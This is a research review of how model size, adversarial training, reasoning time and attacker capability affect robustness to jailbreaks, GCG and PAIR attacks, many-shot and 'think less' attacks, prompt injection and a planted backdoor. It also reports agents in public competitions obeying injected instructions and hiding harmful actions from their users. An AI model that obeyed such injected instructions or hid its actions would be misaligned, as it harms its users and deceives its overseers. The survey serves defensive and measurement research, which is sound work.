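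More computation improves robustness only slightly in this setting. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers and fitted a curve to the best accuracy under attack at each level of computation. That accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplied it by about 1.02, for example from 60% to just over 61%.

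Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a more efficient training recipe and reached a record 74% accuracy under attack, when the best ordinary classifiers scored close to 100% on unaltered images. Their fitted curves level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. People also scored only about 90% in the team's small test, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels, so part of the gap between 74% and a perfect score came from flaws in the test.

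### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a much larger experiment on two families of downloadable language models. Pythia, a family built for research, has ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is far more capable, and the experiment covered its sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

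In six of the seven tasks, the model chooses between two answers. It decides whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, or which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 did only the first four of these. The seventh task tests whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests.

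An attack's success is easy to define when the model chooses between two answers, since the attack works if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that the model got right before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't raise its attack success rate.

The three main attacks each add a short string of tokens to the end of the prompt. RandomToken tries strings at random. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to find better ones, so the attacker needs access to the weights. BEAST searches for strings without using gradients.

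Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time but against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

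Average performance was a poor predictor of these differences in robustness. The largest Pythia model was more accurate than the smallest on film reviews (almost 96%, against 86%) and on word length (96%, against 88%), but it was more robust only on film reviews. On spam, robustness rose and fell as model size increased, though even the smallest model was 98% accurate without an attack.

On the refusal task, by contrast, larger models were consistently more robust. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe larger models learned more from it. This would also fit the RLHF result at Anthropic. But Alibaba trained these models, so the researchers couldn't hold the safety training method fixed.

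The results were more regular from the attacker's side. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the attacker's computation, the results roughly follow a straight line:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log κ + b

When the attack success rate ρ is small, it is roughly proportional to κ^a, where κ is the computation used. If a were 1, doubling the computation would raise a 1% success rate to about 2%. The slope a was usually smaller for larger models, though not on every task. Since the curves rise smoothly, a low success rate at one budget doesn't guarantee a low rate at a larger budget.

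### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, using the current model as the target, and added the results to a growing pool. They trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and from clean data, saved a copy, and began the next round with a slightly stronger attack. The largest models went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60, so every size received a similar amount of computation.

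On several tasks, adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean examples usually held steady or improved, so these tasks show little sign of the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and the total was also higher. Models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

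Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data under a preregistered plan to estimate how much defensive computation a model of N parameters needs to keep GCG's success rate at or below 10%. On the spam task, the required computation grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defensive computation. Pretraining it takes ten times as much computation, so the defence shrinks as a share of the total, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters. The exponents for three other tasks were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49.

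These exponents may make large models look better than they are, as Canale acknowledges. Small models went through more rounds, and their training attacks grew stronger more slowly, which probably inflated the resources needed to defend them. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but with so few sizes the exponent could lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

### Attacks outside the training data

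Developers rarely know in advance which attack a model will face, so it matters whether adversarial training carries over to other attacks. Training against GCG carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack, at every model size. Training against RandomToken, a weak attack, helped much less against GCG, whose success rate fell from over 95% to under 75% on small Pythia models. Large models benefited even less. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained on RandomToken met the 10% target against GCG.

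Protection also depended on where the attack appeared in the prompt. During training, the adversarial string always came at the end. When Howe and colleagues moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small models improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model size was reliably protected, though they ran this compute-intensive test only once per model. Similarly, the KataGo developers' patches stopped known attacks but failed against variants.

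Canale's own training runs illustrate how much a defender gains from knowing the attack. Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 chat models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that a hidden trigger made them give a set bad answer. Safety training that included the trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, but training without the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five sizes. An ordinary benchmark would almost never contain the trigger, so its average score would not reveal the backdoor.

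### The balance between attack and defence

More computation helps both attacker and defender, so Howe and colleagues also measured which side gains more. They plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line of slope m means that the computation the attacker needs grows as D^m, where D is the defender's computation. With a slope of 1, both sides could double their computation and the success rate would stay the same.

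For Pythia on the spam task, the slope was below 1 at every size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defence computation multiplies the computation the attacker needs by only 1.41. If the attacker doubles their computation, the defender has to quadruple its own to hold the attack's success rate at 2%. The slopes were even worse for the defender against a new attack or a string in a new position.

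Howe and colleagues still think that defence could gain the advantage at larger sizes, because the lines for larger models lie higher on the plot. A developer who builds a larger model and also does more adversarial training moves up to a higher line as well as along it. Suppose that the slope is 0.5 and that a model ten times larger takes five times as much compute to attack for the same defence compute. Increasing both model size and defence compute tenfold would then multiply the compute needed for an attack by 5 × 3.16, or about 16. Attack compute would rise faster than defence compute, even though it would rise more slowly at any fixed model size.

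This is an extrapolation from small classifiers, and part of the effect is mechanical. Every attack has to run the model, and larger models take more compute to run, so attacks need more compute as size grows even if the model is no harder to fool. The plot also compares unlike quantities. A developer does adversarial training once for all attackers, but the attack compute is measured for a single input. The slope therefore can't show whether an attacker has enough compute to carry out an attack.

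A better defence could also change the slope. Howe and colleagues point out that generating training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute and that other methods need less. They tested one filter, which rejects prompts containing improbable text, but BEAST got past it on a random sample. They left combining defences to future work.

### The attacker's bill

Most attack success rates come with a limit on the number of attempts, as if every attempt cost the same. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. Let R(λ) be the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within λ steps, and let C(λ) be the average number of operations per request up to that point. Plotting R against C as λ increases gives a risk-compute curve. The computation needed to reach 50% risk is

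C@0.5 = min over λ of { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 }

and it counts as infinite if the attack never reaches 50% within the allowed steps.

The experiments tested each model on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, with up to ten attack steps per request. Of the three attacks, JailBroken wraps the request in ready-made templates, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite it after each failure, and GCG is the gradient attack from the earlier experiments. An 8-billion-parameter (8B) language model classified each answer as harmful or harmless. The table gives C@0.5 in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

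| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after stage 1 | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after stage 2 | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
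| Tulu 3 8B, after stage 3 | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold under GCG but only 2.8-fold under templates. Much of the GCG increase comes from running a bigger model. The number of operations needed to run a model is proportional to its parameter count, and the 7B model has roughly 14 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model. Each GCG step takes as much compute as running the target about 131 times, so the target accounts for most of the total. Dividing 20 by 14 leaves a factor of about 1.4 for extra attack effort. The real factor could be nearer 2, because the total also includes the judge, which uses the same compute whatever the target and so makes up a larger share when the target is small.

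The calculation is different for templates, where each attempt runs the target once and the judge once. The judge is larger than any of these Qwen2.5 models and processes more text, so a bigger target adds fairly little compute per attempt. Much of the 2.8-fold rise therefore probably comes from needing more attempts, perhaps twice as many. By this rough estimate, the extra effort needed to reach 50% risk was similar for the two attacks.

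The success rates after ten steps, which don't depend on price, fell by 26 percentage points under GCG but by only 5 under templates. The larger model was harder to break with GCG, but templates still worked on nearly every request.

None of these running times would stop a determined attacker. A full GCG run against all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or at most about three minutes per request. Templates took an hour or less for the whole set.

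GCG needs the target's weights, but an attacker can sometimes avoid this requirement by tuning the attack on a different model. Strings tuned on Qwen2.5 0.5B worked on 15% of requests to the newer Qwen3 8B. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so more tuning on the small model would probably not have helped much.

### Robustness lost in later training

The Tulu 3 results cover one model of fixed size at successive stages of post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Stage 1 trains the model to imitate good answers. Stage 2 trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and stage 3 rewards it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics.

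The model gained most of its protection in stage 1 and lost some of it in the later stages. The success rate of template attacks rose from 50% after stage 1 to 67% after stage 2 and 90% after stage 3. GCG and PAIR also became much more effective after stage 2 but changed little after stage 3. The final version, which is the one developers normally release, was less robust to all three attacks than the version after stage 1.

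Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the answer pairs in stage 2 included too few attacks, and that the stage 3 rewards for correct answers made refusals a lower priority. They didn't test either explanation, and they observed the result in only one model. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that further training for general usefulness preserves robustness.

Extra safety training can also make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with additional reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. Within ten steps, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests to the safety-trained version, down from 98% for the original. GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, which a tester using only PAIR would have missed. The success rate of templates barely changed. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference between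 PAIR and GCG to the training prompts, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

The protection was also uneven across topics. For the safety-trained model, reaching 50% risk with templates took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. An attacker interested in cybercrime needs only the smaller amount of computation, regardless of the average over all topics.

These results depend on an automated judge, which makes mistakes, and none of the three attacks was adapted to a particular model's defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that adaptive attacks would make the models look less robust.

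### Later studies of size

Studies from the second half of 2026 give little reason to expect robustness to improve steadily with model size. *JailBound* (2026) reports that in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families, a mid-sized model (14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively) was easier to jailbreak than both smaller and larger ones. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. The attack's success rate against Qwen2.5 rose with size to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B did ordinary tasks about as well, but the attack succeeded against it only 27.1% of the time. Parameter count can't explain that gap, which could come from differences in training.

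*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven open models. The larger models generally resisted jailbreaks better. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, but with only seven models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The models also came from different developers, so they differed in more than size.

Some attacks work better on larger models. Canale's review of earlier research describes many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. These attacks needed fewer examples to succeed on larger models.

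Size seems to help more consistently when nobody is choosing the worst input. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on text split into tokens at random, in ways they rarely see. On mathematics problems in several languages, a 4-billion-parameter model lost 21% of its score and a 14-billion-parameter model lost 16%, although their normal scores were almost the same. Robustness to random disturbances is an average, so improving it does not necessarily improve robustness against an attacker who searches for the most harmful disturbance.

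All these models are small by current standards. Howe and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters and Ehghaghi and colleagues at 8 billion. Canale went up to 72 billion in a pilot that used one training recipe at every size, but the pilot measured errors on fixed two-choice questions, with no attacker. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while that needed to correct stated preferences for things like power and wealth grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. Both rose more steeply among the largest models, so a trend fitted to small models may underestimate the computation needed for bigger ones.

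*CoDeL* (2026) trains AI agents against prompt injection using models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it is also unclear whether its defence would work better or worse with larger models. Larger models might notice sooner that an agent has drifted from its task, because they keep track of long conversations better. But they also follow instructions better, which could make them more likely to obey a plausible false instruction.

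## Experiments on reasoning time and attacker strength

A model's size is fixed after training, but the amount of reasoning it does can vary between requests. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Longer reasoning takes more computation and tends to raise scores in subjects such as mathematics. Attackers can also use capable models to write attacks and revise them after each failure.

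### More time to think

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They varied how much reasoning they asked for and did no adversarial training for the tasks.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked block of text written by the attacker. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word. The attacks included long prompts full of bad examples and an AI attacker with up to 25 tries. One attack used the model's weights to optimise the model's internal representation of the input, which an ordinary user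 could not do.

On these tasks, attack success usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased, if the attacker's resources stayed the same. In a few cases it rose at first, and Zaremba and colleagues think this is because a model with very little time to reason could not follow the attacker's instructions either.

The results for harmful requests were mixed. The researchers combined 60 such requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. By this measure, more reasoning made the models substantially safer. But when the AI attacker could rewrite the requests, it succeeded within a few tries however long the models reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to unclear rules than to poor robustness. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, and OpenAI's policy might allow the general information that the model gave, even though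 the grader counted it as harmful. This explanation is plausible, but someone seeking the information would still have obtained it.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and about twice as many, 22.6, at the highest, with no clear trend across the three levels in between. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

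Attackers can also target the reasoning itself with a "think less" attack, which gets the model to cut its reasoning short. This was often effective against o1-mini but much less so against o1-preview. Asking for more reasoning helped on average, but not on every input. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

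### When attackers can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, allowing between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When they judged only the final answers, their results agreed with OpenAI's. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. The rate at which it kept a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed with the budget.

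Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning, counting a failure if malicious content appeared anywhere in it. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. On planted instructions, the score of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being malicious, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one malicious token in L tokens is at least

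1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens but 80% for 16,000.

Much of this effect comes from the scoring rule, under which longer reasoning can add failures but never remove them, even if the model later rejects the planted instruction. Wu and colleagues accept that failures in the reasoning matter little when the attacker only wants to control the final output. They matter much more when the model reveals a password or a dangerous recipe, which leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning. The two papers therefore agree about final answers, but reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about what the attacker can see.

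Hiding a model's reasoning may not prevent harm if the model can use tools while it reasons, because a harmful action can take effect before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls in their reasoning. One model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

Seeing a target's reasoning can also help an attacker improve the next attempt, even if the attacker cares only about the target's final action. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, tested this for prompt injection on recent Gemini models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They judged each attack only by the target's action. Gemini 3.8 Flash, attacked by a copy of itself with 150 tries, resisted in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden from the attacker and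 61% when it was visible. For the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, resistance to the same attacker fell from 100% to 92%. Two older models lost only two percentage points each.

### Where extra reasoning stops helping

OpenAI also tested a version of o1 on images that other researchers had altered to fool a different chatbot. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning cut the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. They argue that reasoning helps only if the model can still make enough sense of the attacked input to follow its instructions.

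To test this, they took an open reasoning model that gained little robustness from longer reasoning and used adversarial training, retraining the part that processes images on attacked examples. Longer reasoning then improved robustness significantly. One altered photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model wrongly concluded that there was no snout and answered incorrectly.

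For harmful requests, models may settle on an answer too early for reasoning to make much difference. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier used a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse. Its accuracy was 76% to 88% after adjusting for unequal numbers of refusals and non-refusals.

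Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both, so none improved on both types of request. A test that used only harmful requests would have made the fourth model look safer without showing that it also refused more harmless ones.

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO*, a 2026 paper on safer reasoning, reports that on one set of disguised harmful requests, safety-related text made up 27.9% of the reasoning when models refused and 15.7% when they complied. The share also fell as attacks became more complex. This is a correlation, and the findings of Ri and colleagues suggest that a model already likely to refuse may simply write more about safety.

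In a study covered by Fortune (2025), attack success rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at natural lengths and at least 80% with extended reasoning. The attack filled the reasoning with harmless material, which drew attention away from the harmful instruction. This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's main experiments, because there the defender asked for more reasoning, whereas here the attacker influenced what the extra reasoning was about.

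### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the strength of both attackers and targets. They retrained 22 open models to remove their refusals, so that they would work as attackers, and set them against 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across more than 600 pairs, the attackers used four methods meant to imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

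They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

The attack success rate ρ then follows an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line in log odds:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = k · δ + b

The typical values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An attacker with the same score as its target would therefore succeed on about 31% of requests. To succeed on half, it would need a lead of 0.46 on the log-odds scale, such as a score of 79% against the target's 70%.

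More capable models were better attackers and, in general, harder targets. A curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family also predicted results for closed reasoning models fairly well. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training was responsible, and they left these models out of the typical curve. An exam score does not measure a target's defences directly, so it works as a substitute only while developers put similar effort into safety training.

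The researchers used the curve to forecast how human red-teamers would fare against stronger models, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. By their formula, that person would succeed on 64% of requests to a target scoring 80%, 31% to one with the same score as the person, 11% to one scoring 95%, and 0.7% to one scoring 99%. Near the top of the scale, a few badly written exam questions could change the forecast substantially.

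It also assumes that people work without help from comparable AI systems. The formula predicts that someone using an attack model as capable as the target would succeed on 31% of requests, however capable both models became. If the attack model scored 85% and the target 90%, the rate would be 17%. A deployed model that never changed would become easier to attack as attack models improved. For a target scoring 70%, predicted success rises from 17% to 68% as the attacker's score improves from 60% to 85%.

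### AI attackers in 2026

The newer evidence mostly concerns prompt injection, while Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks, so it can test their general argument but not the exact numbers on their curve.

Old human-written attacks now succeed much less often. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks collected in a public red-teaming competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *SIR* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, found that one handwritten attack worked 16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 4% on Opus 4.8 and never on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An AI attacker that improved its own attacks still succeeded at substantial rates against all three. The handwritten attacks were static, so their decline does not show that people can no longer devise new ones that work.

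OpenAI went further and trained a model specifically to attack others. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained GPT-5.5 by trial and error against a varied group of models that were learning to resist its attacks at the same time. The training used about as much computation as the same stage for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

The researchers compared attackers on scenarios from an earlier human competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An untrained GPT-5.5, limited to writing a single attack, did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could test attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

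This result shows a weakness in using exam scores to measure attackers. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so the two would probably score similarly on a general exam, yet GPT-Red was the better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that specialised training might cause this kind of departure from their curve.

The assumption that safeguards would stay the same also proved wrong. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded against it less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios. None of the competition's original human attacks worked against GPT-5.6. On harder attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, the model resisted more than half the time, and up to 89% of the time on one set.

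These are large gains from adversarial training, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but the researchers did not retrain it against the finished model. A retrained GPT-Red might do better than 4%, since retraining helped adversaries beat patched versions of KataGo.

### Testing the gap on Gemini

Kurakin and colleagues came closer to a direct test of the capability gap by using several Gemini models as both attackers and targets. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 copies of the attacking model worked together to make the target take an unrelated but harmless action. In one example, they tried to make an assistant that was booking a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure. This tested whether the target obeyed planted instructions, not whether it could recognise danger, so the targets might resist a plainly harmful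 instruction more. The Gemini targets also ran without the external filters that Google normally adds.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
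| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Argon was the strongest attacker against every target and also the hardest target to attack. The three Flash models differed little as attackers, so most of the evidence that attacker strength matters comes from Argon. In a further test of five attackers, those with higher scores on ExploitBench, which measures skill at exploiting software flaws, generally did better. But for jailbreaks, Panfilov and colleagues had found that attack success was most strongly linked to scores on the social-science parts of their exam. The most useful measure of an attacker's capability may therefore depend on the type of attack.

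The capability gap does not fully explain the resistance rates in the table. When a Gemini model attacked a copy of itself, the gap was zero, yet resistance ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Argon. If general capability affected robustness only through the gap, those figures would be about the same. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted in fewer than 10% of scenarios despite high scores on ordinary benchmarks. Differences in safety training are a likely cause of both results, as with the early Llama models.

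An attacker's ability to learn from experience also made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35% of scenarios when Argon had no record of earlier successes, but in only 5% when Argon could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Human red-teamers carry lessons from one request to another, but the attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments could not. The curve from those experiments may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve, with or without AI help.

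A more capable model can make a better defender, a better attacker or both, so a target's benchmark score poorly predicts how often attacks on it will succeed. The capability gap between attacker and target is more informative, provided that the measure of capability reflects skill at attacking and the target's safety training. The attacker's budget also matters. Argon resisted every attack from the Flash models within 150 attempts, but only 87% when the attacker was also Argon, and 66% when that attacker had up to 320 attempts. A developer who had tested Argon only against Flash models would have reported perfect resistance. Such a figure can go out of date as soon as a better attacker becomes available, even if the target has not changed.

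## Comparisons of capability and robustness across released models

People choosing between released models can find dozens of benchmark scores but much less information about resistance to attack. That gap would matter less if benchmark scores predicted robustness. Several groups have tested whether they do by measuring the correlation between the two kinds of score across a dozen or more models. Any correlation is harder to interpret here than in the experiments on model size, which held the training recipe fixed, because released models differ in size, data, safety training and release date all at once.

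### One capability score from many benchmarks

The method comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, who use the word to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They checked how far each safety benchmark measured capability, because a company could easily safetywash if the benchmarks mostly measured that.

They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. If B(i, j) is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and w(j) is that benchmark's weight, then

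capability(i) = Σ w(j) · B(i, j), summed over all benchmarks j

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Ren and colleagues then calculated a rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They treated anything under 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.675.

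| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Ordinary language questions with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same idea with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 templates that people had used in practice | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model writes and refines | −0.43 |
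| GCG | Strings of tokens found with gradients | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A (images) | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.98 |
| PGD (images) | Tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead the classifier | −0.42 |

The two image tests used 63 adversarially trained classifiers, with accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

All of these tests count as tests of adversarial robustness, including ImageNet-A, which involves no attacker. Their correlations with capability range from almost perfect to clearly negative. ANLI and AdvGLUE are reading tests with right answers, designed to challenge models such as BERT, which are far weaker than today's. Models that read better score higher on them. The ordinary questions that AdvGLUE modifies already had a correlation of 0.62, so the added typos and paraphrases hardly changed what the test measured.

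A jailbreak test measures whether a model declines harmful requests. Capability may help a model recognize a disguised request, but it also helps the model write a harmful answer. A very weak model can look safe because its answers are too muddled to count as harmful, which would lower the correlation between capability and measured safety. Ren and colleagues give more weight to another difference, suggesting that static tests are more open to safetywashing than attacks computed afresh for each model. That explanation fits the image results well but the jailbreak results less well, because the jailbreak prompts were transfer attacks that were not tuned to each model.

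The negative correlations for jailbreaks are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation must reach about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant (p < 0.05), and only the one for TAP does. These results provide no evidence that capability protected models from jailbreaks, and only weak evidence that it made them more vulnerable. The PGD result is based on more models and agrees in direction with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

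In the same study, Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers, had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, scored so that less knowledge counts as safer, had correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88. More capable models contain more knowledge that an attacker could use, so a jailbreak that works equally often on two models can do more harm with the more capable one.

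### Two public competitions

Public competitions are closer to real attacks because participants can change their approach when an attempt fails. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for a share of $171,800 in prizes. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools and rules to follow. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's file.

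Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The study's own success rates are per user session rather than per attempt, and averaged 5.7% when the attacker wrote to the agent directly and 27.1% for prompt injection, for example through a log file. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

Zou and colleagues compared models by taking attacks that had worked on one model and trying them on the others. They plotted the success rates against scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. GPQA is a fair proxy for general capability, since Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.78 between it and their capability score. More capable models tended to be a little less vulnerable, with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed greatly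 in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but its robustness did not improve correspondingly.

A second competition covered 13 newer models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. This time all attacks were prompt injections, and in nearly every scenario they succeeded only if the agent also concealed the harmful action from its user. The organisers had vendors switch off any extra filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

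The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The difference was only about threefold on a measure closer to the worst case, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. That share was 35% (13 of 37) for Opus and 100% for Gemini. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants had not run out of attacks when the competition ended.

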